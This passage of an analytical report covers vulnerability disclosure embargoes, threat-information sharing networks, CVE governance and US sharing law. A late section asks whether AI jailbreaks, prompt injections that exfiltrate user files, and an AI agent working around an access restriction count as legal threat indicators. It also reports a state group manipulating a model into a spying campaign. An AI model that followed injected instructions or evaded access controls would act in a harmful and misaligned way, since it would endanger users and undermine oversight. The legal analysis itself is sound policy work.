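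Smaller operating-system projects complained too. FreeBSD's developers learned of the flaw around Christmas, about eleven days before the news broke. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, called the process "selective disclosure" in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclsoure of Intel CPU Bug*. DragonFly BSD got no advance warning, but one of its developers had fixes within about 48 hours, according to Sherrill's *Intel vulnerability discussion* (2018).

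DragonFly's quick work suggests that Intel's argument fails for projects that write their own fixes, since earlier notice could have protected their users sooner. But the details were public by then, which must have helped DragonFly work quickly. A fix in its public source code during the embargo might also have revealed the flaw, as the Linux fix did.

Coordinators sometimes delay telling a supplier about a flaw if they doubt it will keep to the embargo, and Manion thought this might have happened in this case. In 2017 OpenBSD had released its fix for KRACK, a flaw in Wi-Fi, weeks before the agreed publication date. The researcher who found the flaw had reluctantly allowed the early release and later regretted it.

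A project left out of an embargo can still make the flaw public, though. In 2018 de Raadt spoke publicly about another Intel flaw, which was under an embargo OpenBSD had not joined. A former FreeBSD security officer wrote a working exploit within hours, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling*, a critical account of OpenBSD. OpenBSD's developers said they had found the flaw themselves.

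Small cloud companies also objected on commercial grounds, because the largest providers had months to prepare. Katie McLaughlin's employer, Divio, learned of the flaws when the public did and switched its customers' sites to read-only while it waited for fixes. Jonathan Corbet of LWN, the Linux news site that published Edge's report, worried that advance notice would give big providers a competitive advantage.

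Cook defended the embargo, saying that if the news had come out in July, everyone would have waited months for a fix. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer on the same panel, replied that state spies had probably learned of the flaws along with the insiders, so the community should have worked on them openly. Huang may be right about the spies, but working openly would also have revealed the flaws to ordinary criminals.

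The secrecy probably also made the patches worse, because few people could test them. Corbet said some of the Spectre patches did not fix what they were supposed to. Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer, and other updates stopped some AMD machines from starting. Manion blamed the difficulty of the problem and, in some cases, a lack of time. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), the chairmen of the two congressional committees involved told CERT/CC that late notice to companies that need to test patches can greatly increase the risk.

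Manion called the process "reasonably successful", though perhaps too focused on preventing leaks. The embargo is easiest to defend in its first months, when nobody had a fix. By November, clues were public and companies were already testing fixes, so there was less left to keep secret and more reason to let others prepare.

Arm changed its practice when researchers found a fourth variant in 2018. It told affected manufacturers about a month before publication and briefed the US Department of Homeland Security. Long embargoes continued, however. When researchers reported a new Intel flaw in August 2022, Intel asked them to keep it secret until August 2023, according to *Downfall*, the paper describing the flaw.

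### The risk of telling one more company

Each company that joins an embargo can start work sooner, but it can also leak. Suppose each of n recipients has the same chance p of leaking, and one recipient's leak doesn't make another's more or less likely. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Recipients | If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
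| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% |

The risk of a leak depends as much on the length of the embargo as on the number of recipients. If the 0.1% is each recipient's risk per week, 200 recipients have an 18.1% chance of a leak in one week. Ten recipients reach the same risk after 20 weeks. This is one reason Manion recommends shorter embargoes for cases with more participants.

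Real leaks are not independent. If someone breaks into a mailing list that all the recipients share, the secret leaks from all of them at once. When recipients tend to leak together, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the table shows. But people may be less careful when they know that hundreds of others have the same information, which would raise that chance. The formula also leaves out researchers who find the flaw independently and outsiders who work it out from a patch, as happened with Meltdown.

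Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had warned, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. That suggests a risk well below 1% per recipient in an ordinary case. But a flaw in nearly every computer interests journalists and spies much more than most cases do, and Manion thought that one this large was unlikely to stay secret through a long embargo.

The formula understates how much the benefit of adding a recipient varies. A company that has to write its own fix gains a lot from early notice, while one that only has to install somebody else's patch gains less, though it can still arrange staff and testing. Intel and Arm gave priority to companies that could help with the fixes. CERT/CC tells a wider group and accepts the greater risk of a leak.

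### Permanent channels

Companies can use standing mailing lists instead of assembling a new group for every flaw. Organisations that package Linux into complete operating systems, such as Debian and Red Hat, use private lists run by the Openwall security project. Members receive encrypted reports, and the lists' policy has long limited embargoes to 14 days, after which the details go to a public list. An older list, vendor-sec, shut down in 2011 after its moderator discovered that an intruder had broken into the server and could read members' messages. Individual projects can also keep their own lists, and OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* includes creating one as a step.

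FIRST helps response teams find and trust one another before an emergency. A company that discovers a flaw in a competitor's product can look up the right team in FIRST's directory. Members also meet in special interest groups, one of which worked on the guidelines for disclosure among many suppliers.

ISACs mostly deal with attacks. In the IT-ISAC, which serves the technology sector, a member that notices an attack can send the details to the centre's analysts, who warn the other members without naming the victim. Those members can then search their own networks for the same attacker. Manion would tell ISACs about a secret flaw only when their sector is acutely affected, so they will often learn of it when the public does.

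ISAC leaders say that members share only if they trust the group. Denise Anderson, who heads the health sector's ISAC, said at a 2026 conference panel that when the financial sector's ISAC began, banks did not want their names on what they shared, which discouraged others from contributing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). She said members shared more once they could see who else was sharing. This is only one leader's recollection, but it fits Gal-Or and Ghose's prediction that one firm's sharing encourages another's.

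CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, founded in 2021, brings together government agencies and large technology, telecommunications and security companies. Participants plan for major attacks and compare observations during them. When Log4Shell became public, they exchanged findings in a shared Slack channel. Such a group is most useful after a flaw is public, when a cloud provider may see attacks that a software supplier cannot.

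### Labels and automatic warnings

Someone who receives a warning needs to know who else may see it. FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that the sender puts on a document or message:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know |
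| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

FIRST's 2020 guidelines are labeled TLP:WHITE, which FIRST renamed TLP:CLEAR in 2022. Recipients follow the labels by convention rather than by contract, so a sender's main protection is that someone who ignores them may not receive the next warning.

People can read a labelled email, but a company that receives thousands of warnings a day needs software to sort them. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for describing attacks, attackers and the signs they leave. This invented and slightly simplified example describes a computer that is searching for Log4Shell victims:

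| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| type | indicator | Marks the item as a sign of an attack |
| name | Log4Shell scanner | Tells people what it is |
| pattern | ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.7' | Gives the network address to look for |
| valid_from | 2021-12-10 | Gives the start date |
| valid_until | 2021-12-17 | Gives the date to stop looking |
| marking | TLP:GREEN | Limits who may see it |

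TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the protocol for sending these items between organisations. A company's software connects to a TAXII server, retrieves anything added since its last connection and can pass the results directly to a firewall. Companies use the two standards mainly to share signs of attacks. People discussing an unpatched flaw under embargo are more likely to use encrypted email with a short list of recipients.

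Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Department of Homeland Security opened in 2016 and CISA took over, uses both standards. When a participant submits an indicator, CISA removes irrelevant personal information, along with the sender's identity unless the sender agrees to be named. Other participants then receive the indicator through TAXII. However, a firewall that immediately blocks every address it receives could turn away real customers, because an address that an attacker rented in December may belong to an innocent business in January.

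## Does sharing get flaws fixed faster?

To fix a flaw, the supplier usually has to write a patch, and then everyone who uses the product has to install it. There is reasonable evidence that publishing a flaw makes suppliers write patches faster, weaker evidence that public lists make customers install them sooner, and very little evidence about what the private networks achieve.

### How quickly suppliers write patches

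A supplier pays for a patch, but its customers suffer most of the harm while they wait for one. In the economic model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a coordinator such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the supplier decides when to release its patch. Without outside pressure, the supplier releases it later than would be best for society. A shorter period of secrecy leads the supplier to release the patch sooner, because it also bears some of the harm from attacks on its customers. More time does not always produce a better patch.

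In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues examined data on both suppliers and attackers. Suppliers responded quickly when a flaw was disclosed immediately, but attacks also became more frequent before tailing off. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang later estimated that disclosure made a supplier nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

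Comparing public disclosure with private reporting is difficult because finders choose which flaws to publish. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the four researchers' data for 2001–2003. In the plot, publicly disclosed flaws did not get patches sooner than privately reported ones, but the plot does not account for severity. If finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and suppliers fix those first, secrecy will look more effective than it is. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that suppliers patched flaws that threaten confidentiality or integrity faster than those that threaten availability. A statistical model can adjust for such differences between flaws only if they were recorded.

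The data are also more than twenty years old. Many suppliers now expect a deadline like Project Zero's 90 days, so they may already schedule fixes with the threat of disclosure in mind.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared patching times for flaws shared by different numbers of suppliers. It separated direct rivals from companies in other markets with the same flaw. A browser maker, for example, might hurry because customers will notice if a competing browser is patched first, or because a company in another market could publish a patch and reveal the flaw. The study found that both kinds of company affected patching times. However, code used by many suppliers is probably more important, and attracts more attention, than code used by one, which could also affect how quickly it is patched.

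Even if sharing information about a flaw speeds up the average patch, suppliers may still release their patches at different times. *The Attack of the Clones* used data from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million Windows computers to follow 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten programs, including Chrome, Firefox and Adobe Reader. Eighty were in code that two programs shared. The median gap between the two patches was 11 days, and the longest was 118. A common embargo date is meant to prevent such gaps.

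### How quickly organisations install them

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers have used. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) compares these with other flaws, using scans of more than a million organisations by Bitsight, a security ratings company. Half of the listed flaws that Bitsight detected were gone within 175 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted flaws. Organisations met CISA's deadlines, which mostly ranged from a week to six months, for only 40% of listed flaws. The scans cover internet-facing machines and could detect about a fifth of the flaws in the catalog.

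On these figures, organisations fix listed flaws about 3.5 times as fast as unlisted ones. But CISA lists flaws because attackers are using them, and a company that reads about the attacks in the news may fix the flaws quickly without consulting the catalog. Listed flaws are also more widespread, so they may more often be in popular products that are easy to update.

Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports Bitsight's finding that organisations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast when the flaws were on CISA's list, but that listing made almost no difference for medium flaws. This counts against a large effect from listing alone, because a warning from CISA should add the most for medium flaws, which companies otherwise have little reason to fix quickly. Companies may be using the list mainly to choose among flaws that already worried them.

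US federal agencies, which have to obey the deadlines, were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet them. Both groups can read the same list, so the difference suggests that an order to patch works better than information alone, but it isn't proof because agencies differ from companies in other ways. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) noted that there was still little data on the effects of US government patching mandates.

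Newer data come from Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners and contributed to Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Qualys' *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time from detecting a listed flaw to closing it held steady at 9 days. Over four years, the number of instances (one flaw on one machine, for example) among Qualys' customers rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. The share still open after 28 days fell from about 45% to 35%, but because the total grew so much, the number still open rose from 31 million to 184 million.

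*The Broken Physics of Remediation* (Abbasi, 2026), another Qualys study, found that 15% of organisations had already patched a flaw by the time CISA listed it. These organisations must have learned of the flaw from another source, such as its CVE record or the supplier's notice, so the result is better evidence for publishing flaws than for cataloguing attacks.

The absolute times vary too much between studies to rely on. According to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, Verizon's median time to patch rose in 2026 from 32 days the year before, while Qualys reported 9 days. Bitsight's average for critical flaws was 4.5 months, according to Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*, but *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) put the median at 1,668 days, or more than four and a half years. Qualys's data covers customers who pay to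 have their machines scanned, while Bitsight's also covers organisations that may not know a vulnerable machine exists.

Comparisons within a single dataset are safer. The study of critical flaws found that the average time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record had fallen to about 33 days by 2024, but fixes had not sped up to match.

### What the private networks achieve

The best-documented network is CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, because the 2015 sharing law required government auditors to review it every two years. Its indicators could help a company block an attacker while the company waits for a patch. The Homeland Security inspector general published these figures in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

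| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | Not given |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of items shared depends heavily on one or two contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal partner that had shared about 9 million items stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the items in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The total also counts an indicator twice if it went to both collections.

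Sharing more indicators would not necessarily improve protection. Auditors interviewed eight participants for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022). They found that most indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them, and some marked harmless activity as dangerous. The auditors could not confirm how many indicators CISA had shared, partly because a staff shortage had led CISA to shut down the dashboard that counted them. Their 2020 audit had already concluded that the quality of the information was too poor to reduce threats effectively.

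The participants auditors spoke to in 2025 were more positive and called the system useful. But the auditors asked 135 participants and heard from ten, all private organisations, and people who find a service useful seem more likely to answer questions about it. The system costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $9,500 for each direct participant, although others receive its data through ISACs and commercial products. An earlier audit criticised CISA for missing information about the programme's funding, according to The Record.

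Inspectors general from several departments were more positive in IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). They judged that agencies generally shared information in a timely and adequate way. For Homeland Security, auditors checked a sample of 34 unclassified items. But the audits did not count attacks prevented or measure how much sooner anyone installed a patch. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 after deciding that their assumed successes did not justify the technology and staff costs.

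MeriTalk reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has asked CISA to assess whether agencies use the right mix of sharing methods and whether to retire some.

There seem to be no good data on whether ISACs get flaws fixed faster. The 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cited measured whether companies shared information, but not whether the recipients fixed anything faster. No published study appears to compare the patching times of ISAC members with those of similar non-members. Even that comparison could mislead, because a company with a large security team is more likely both to join an ISAC and to patch quickly. Following the same companies before and after they joined would be more informative.

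### Whether publication helps attackers more

Attackers read public databases too, but recent averages suggest that they often start exploiting a flaw before it becomes public. According to Google's figures for the mean time to exploit, which Abbasi quotes, attacks began on average one day before a patch was available in 2024 and seven days before in 2025. If most attacks instead began soon after a flaw became public, publication might do more harm than good.

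A mean can mislead here. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after each patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before its patch. The mean time from patch to exploitation is (9 × 5 − 115) ÷ 10 = −7 days, although victims of nine of the ten flaws could have patched in time.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) avoids this problem by counting flaws exploited before disclosure separately from those exploited after it. The two researchers, who work at CIRCL, the Luxembourg incident response centre, studied 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. After removing cases with unusable dates, they found 2,389 flaws that were first recorded as exploited after disclosure, by a median of 298 days, and only 69 that were first recorded as exploited before it, by a median of 4.3 days.

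These figures probably make attackers look slower than they are. Most of the dates are when a catalog listed a flaw, which may be months or years after the first attack. CISA's catalog listed 287 flaws on its first day. In an early version of the data, 40% of the exploitation dates were the dates when someone published exploit code. Google's averages and CIRCL's medians therefore don't establish how quickly attacks usually begin. Only 15.7% of the flaws had any dated evidence of a patch, so the data are even less reliable for judging whether the patch or the attack came first.

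The number of attackers who follow may matter more than the first attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000, probably because publication brought in many attackers who had not known about the flaws.

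Householder and colleagues, whom the CIRCL researchers also cite, found public exploit code for only 3,164 of 75,807 CVE entries, or about 4%. When code did appear, the median delay was two days and the mean was 91 days.

Supporters of publication reply that attackers can often work out a flaw anyway by comparing the old code with the patched code, as someone may have done with Log4j. If skilled attackers can do this, leaving a flaw out of the databases mainly hides it from the people defending systems, who have less time to study every update.

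The reply is strongest for open-source software, where anyone can read the change. Comparing two versions of a closed program takes more skill, so a detailed public description may still help less capable attackers. Speed also matters. *The Attack of the Clones* found that typically no more than 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch when exploits came out.

The argument doesn't apply when there is no patch to study. Publishing an unpatched flaw helps people who can switch off the vulnerable feature but exposes those who can't. For 59 flaws in the CIRCL data, evidence of exploitation appeared before evidence of a patch, with a median gap of 7.6 days.

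## Who runs and pays for these systems, and what law protects the companies that share?

The US government pays for the CVE list, and a US law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share threat data. Both the funding and the legal protection are uncertain. CVE's contract came within a day of expiring in April 2025, and the law has lapsed at least twice since that September. The European Union and China go further and require suppliers to report certain flaws to the authorities.

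### How CVE is governed

A board sets policy for the CVE Program. The CVE Board (2026) minutes for January 7 list members from CISA, MITRE, Cisco, the networking company F5, and Black Duck, which sells code-checking tools. Companies therefore help write the rules for publishing flaws in their own products. According to the CVE Program, the board also creates working groups that deal with particular subjects and report back to it.

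MITRE runs the CVE Program from day to day and serves as the board's secretariat, a role that the *CVE Board Charter* (2020) lists separately from full membership. CISA pays for the work, which gives it a lot of influence because the board can change the rules but can't pay the analysts who apply them.

When CISA published its plan for better CVE data in September 2026, outside experts could do little except criticise it. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports two of their complaints: that the plan did not address software identifiers (the inconsistent product names that cause false alarms), and that CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure progress.

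Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, anyone who thinks a record is wrong can dispute it by first sending their reasons to the CNA responsible for the record. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they can take the dispute to the CNA's root and then to the top-level root, each of which repeats the same steps. After that, a Council of Roots can intervene. If the objection is valid but the CNA refuses to change the record, a CNA of last resort adds a "DISPUTED" tag. According to MITRE, disputes are more common after publication than before, often because the supplier had no process for handling security reports or because the two sides communicated badly.

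In 2023, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, discovered that somebody had obtained a CVE number for an old curl bug without telling the project. The NVD had scored the bug 9.8. Stenberg said it wasn't a vulnerability, since the worst it could do was make curl wait the wrong length of time before retrying a download. The NVD cut the score to 3.3, and the record stayed up, marked as disputed. The curl project has since become a CNA, so it now gets to decide first whether a flaw in curl should receive a CVE number.

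### The contract that nearly ended

On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the CVE Board that the government might not renew its contract, which was due to end the next day. The contract paid for the CVE website and about a dozen analysts, according to The Record. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last minute, and board members heard at their meeting that week that there would be no interruption. An interruption would not have erased old records, but suppliers might have had no common number for the next vulnerability like Log4Shell.

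The extension ran until March 2026. The program was still operating in December 2026, but it is less clear how long the current funding will last.

Congress has considered making the arrangement more permanent. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a proposed addition to the annual defence bill that would write CISA's role into law. Officials replied that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Their concern is reasonable, since the program revised its rules for CNAs as recently as August. A law that guaranteed funding but left the rules to the board would avoid this problem, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

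### Three alternatives to a single sponsor

Some board members responded to the scare by forming a non-profit, the CVE Foundation (2025), which they announced the day after MITRE's letter. They argued that no single government should be able to end CVE or shape it to suit its own interests, because the whole world depends on it. The foundation points out that only US agencies have ever funded the program, first the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST, and now CISA. The NSA is an awkward sponsor for a neutral list because it also uses undisclosed flaws for spying.

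In the foundation's plan, CISA would be one of several contributors. CISA responded in September 2025 that CVE should remain a public good and that private control would create a conflict of interest, because software companies may prefer not to disclose flaws in their products. This objection is fair if the foundation depends on suppliers' donations, but weaker if many governments also fund it. Suppliers also already sit on the board, which weakens the objection further.

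ENISA opened the EU's own database, the European Union Vulnerability Database, in May 2025, as a 2022 EU directive required. It gives each flaw a European number and lists any CVE number beside it. It also highlights flaws that attackers are using and those for which European response teams are coordinating the response. European authorities can keep it running whatever the US government decides. But it takes much of its content from CVE, so if CVE stopped, it would at first have far fewer new flaws to list.

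GCVE, which CIRCL in Luxembourg started in April 2025, gives each participating organisation its own number and lets it label flaws without asking a central body. CIRCL's number is 1, so its labels begin "GCVE-1". The number 0 stands for the existing CVE list, so Log4Shell is GCVE-0-2021-44228.

No funder can shut down a system like GCVE, and a researcher whom one organisation turns away can go to another. But two organisations can label the same flaw differently, and nobody has the authority to make them merge the entries. CVE was created to solve this problem, so GCVE seems more useful as a backup, or for flaws that CVE won't accept, than as a replacement. The foundation's plan would disrupt users least, because the numbers would stay the same, but CISA and MITRE would have to give up control.

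### What the 2015 sharing law protects

The private networks rely less on government money than CVE does, but their members worry more about lawsuits. Before 2015, a company that reported a weakness risked antitrust scrutiny, a shareholder lawsuit or the exposure of its secrets, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. CNAS gives the example of the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000. A financial-sector sharing group knew of the virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies.

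The U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions* (2024) describes the two kinds of information that the 2015 sharing law covers. A *cyber threat indicator* is information necessary to identify or describe things such as a security vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, or the harm an incident caused. A *defensive measure* detects, prevents or reduces a threat without damaging anyone else's computers. In the Log4Shell case, the text that triggered the flaw and the address of a machine scanning for victims would both be indicators. A firewall rule that blocked the text would be a defensive measure.

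The U.S. Code's *§ 1503. Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another or with the government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". They must share for a cybersecurity purpose, and recipients must obey any lawful restrictions the sender imposes. This may give a Traffic Light Protocol label more force than convention alone. A company that passes on a TLP:RED indicator is arguably not sharing in accordance with the law, and could lose legal protection.

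Before sharing an indicator, a company has to remove any personal information that it knows is there and that is not directly related to the threat. It can have someone check the indicator or use software to remove the information. The address of a computer sending malicious emails can stay in, but the names of the customers who received them should normally be removed. The duty covers only what the company knows at the time, so an honest mistake does not break the rule.

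*§ 1505. Protection from liability*, in the U.S. Code, requires courts to promptly dismiss claims against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the law. To be protected when sharing with the government, a company generally has to use the approved Homeland Security channel. The protection covers only the sharing, so customers can still sue over the breach itself. Contracts also remain in force, so a company that had signed Intel's confidentiality agreement before Meltdown became public could not have used this law to escape it.

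The antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other respond to threats. It does not let them fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts, or share customer lists or future business plans. For example, two cloud providers can compare the attacks on their networks, but they can't agree on what to charge for extra security.

Shared indicators are also exempt from freedom-of-information laws. Regulators may not use them to punish a company's lawful activities, but may draw on them when writing security rules. Agencies may not force companies to share or make sharing a condition of a contract. This law does not require companies to act on the warnings they receive, so they have one less reason to refuse warnings, but flaws may go unfixed.

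### Does a jailbreak count?

On a narrow reading of the U.S. Code, a description of a chatbot jailbreak is not an indicator. An indicator can describe "a method of defeating a security control", but the Code defines security controls as those that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a computer system or its information. Safeguards that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison protect people outside the system. After a successful jailbreak, the chatbot still works and nobody's files have leaked.

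A developer could argue for a broader reading, but it would stretch words that Congress wrote for attacks on networks, and a company would have to rely on it in court. The argument would be that a model that follows a stranger's instructions against its developer's policy has lost its integrity, much as a hijacked program has. The list of definitions does not define "integrity."

The definition of a "cybersecurity threat" excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service, as well as speech that the First Amendment protects. Jailbreaking a chatbot out of curiosity may fall under these exclusions. They do not apply to a "security vulnerability", and a company may share an indicator to protect against either a threat or a vulnerability. The antitrust exemption, however, applies only when the exchange helps against a threat. A report of such a jailbreak could therefore qualify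 for the shield from lawsuits but not for the antitrust exemption.

The fit varies a lot between flaws. These are readings of the text, and a court might disagree:

| What a company wants to share | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt injection that makes an AI assistant send out a user's files | Strong | It breaches confidentiality |
| A jailbreak that attackers use to make a model break into computers | Fairly strong | It is part of an attack on other systems |
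| An AI agent's way around an access restriction, without instructions to find one | Arguable | A threat needs an unauthorised effort, but the definition doesn't mention a human attacker |
| Signs that a rival is copying a model by training on its answers (distillation) | Doubtful | The rival may only be breaking terms of service |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon | Weak | The harm is outside computer systems |
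| A model's habit of flattering its users | Very weak | It threatens no system or data |

Attackers have already used a model in the second way. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's model into doing 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the law does not specifically address AI. According to CNAS, Homeland Security's guidance on the law, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI either. But CISA has invited AI developers to report threats and vulnerabilities through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and FMG Law says the law's protections apply to such reports. This suggests that CISA thinks the law covers some flaws in AI systems, though it is unclear which ones.

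Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing network for security companies, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the law's existing definitions cover much of what is needed for AI. He still wants Congress to update them, especially for distillation. Daniel also co-wrote the CNAS article, which argues that companies hold back from sharing when they aren't sure what the law covers.

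Wider definitions could expose more personal information, because a jailbreak report may contain a user's conversation with a chatbot, which is usually far more personal than a network address. A broad antitrust exemption might also make it less legally risky for developers to agree on what their models will refuse to discuss. Congress could limit both risks by specifying which kinds of AI flaw the law covers, instead of including anything a company calls unsafe.

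### Lapses and short renewals

CISA 2015 expired on September 30, 2025, at the end of its ten-year term. Companies went without its protection for more than six weeks before Congress renewed it until January 30, 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days. The next renewal, signed on February 3, lasted until September 30 and applied retroactively from the original expiry (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap spending bill then moved the date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

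On December 8, three days before that deadline, House members introduced another stopgap bill with another extension (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

In a November 1 letter, 35 business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce, asked congressional negotiators to put a ten-year renewal of the information-sharing law in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that AI leaves defenders less time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack. The House version of the defence bill has a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not. Separate bills in both chambers would extend the law to 2035.

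Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove lawful speech. He told Roll Call that it would prevent the government from "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters". He objects mainly to what the agency CISA did under President Biden. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials. Trump administration officials also want a simple renewal.

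Paul's amendment has little to do with sharing indicators. The main worry in 2015 was privacy, and the Congressional Research Service says recent reviews by inspectors general found no personal information shared in violation of the law. Paul will give up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027. Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored one of the ten-year bills, is expected to replace him.

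The lapses were also a rough test of how much the law matters. One congressional staff member had predicted that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90%. Daniel, whose members share such information for a living, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Daniel supports renewal, so he has little reason to play down the damage, and his account counts against the staff member's prediction.

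It is weaker evidence of what a permanent expiry would do. Companies could expect Congress to restore the law, and many had contracts with one another that did not depend on it. Government systems would also have continued for a while. CISA told the DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) that it had no near-term plan to close Automated Indicator Sharing even if the law expired.

### A new council for critical infrastructure

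Companies and officials also need to discuss matters other than threat indicators, such as which services to restore first after a large attack. They used to do so in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which Homeland Security had exempted from the usual requirement that federal advisory committees hold open meetings and publish their papers. The Trump administration abolished the council in 2025 over the objections of experts and infrastructure operators, according to *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026).

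CISA established ANCHOR-CI in mid-2026 to replace the old council. Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that it is meant to expand information sharing and strengthen coordination between government and industry. Its value to companies depends heavily on whether they can speak as safely in it as they could in the council.

The 2015 sharing law would fill only part of any gap. It would probably protect an electricity company that told the group about an attacker's method, but probably not one that admitted it could not afford to replace its oldest equipment. The objection to secrecy is that closed meetings also let companies lobby their regulators. An exemption limited to security planning would partly answer that objection.

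### Sharing by choice and reporting by law

A legal duty is one way to overcome the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues predicted. The US has moved towards one for attacks, though not for flaws. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents to CISA, but important details of the rules were still uncertain in September 2026, according to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and a Chinese regulation of 2021 both require suppliers to report flaws:

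| Rule | What companies must report | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2015 sharing law | Nothing | Other companies or the government, if they choose | None |
| US incident reporting law of 2022 | Serious incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are using, and severe incidents | A national response team and ENISA | 24 hours |
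| Chinese regulation of 2021 | Vulnerabilities in their products, whether or not anyone is using them | The industry ministry | 48 hours |

According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2015 law lets information flow continuously in every direction and may help prevent an attack, whereas an incident report goes one way, after the event. The Service suggests that Congress could also require some companies to share indicators, such as the security firms and cloud providers that see the most attacks. That would reduce free-riding, but it could also produce more of the context-free indicators that auditors found in CISA's system, because it is much harder to make a company write a useful report than to make it send one.

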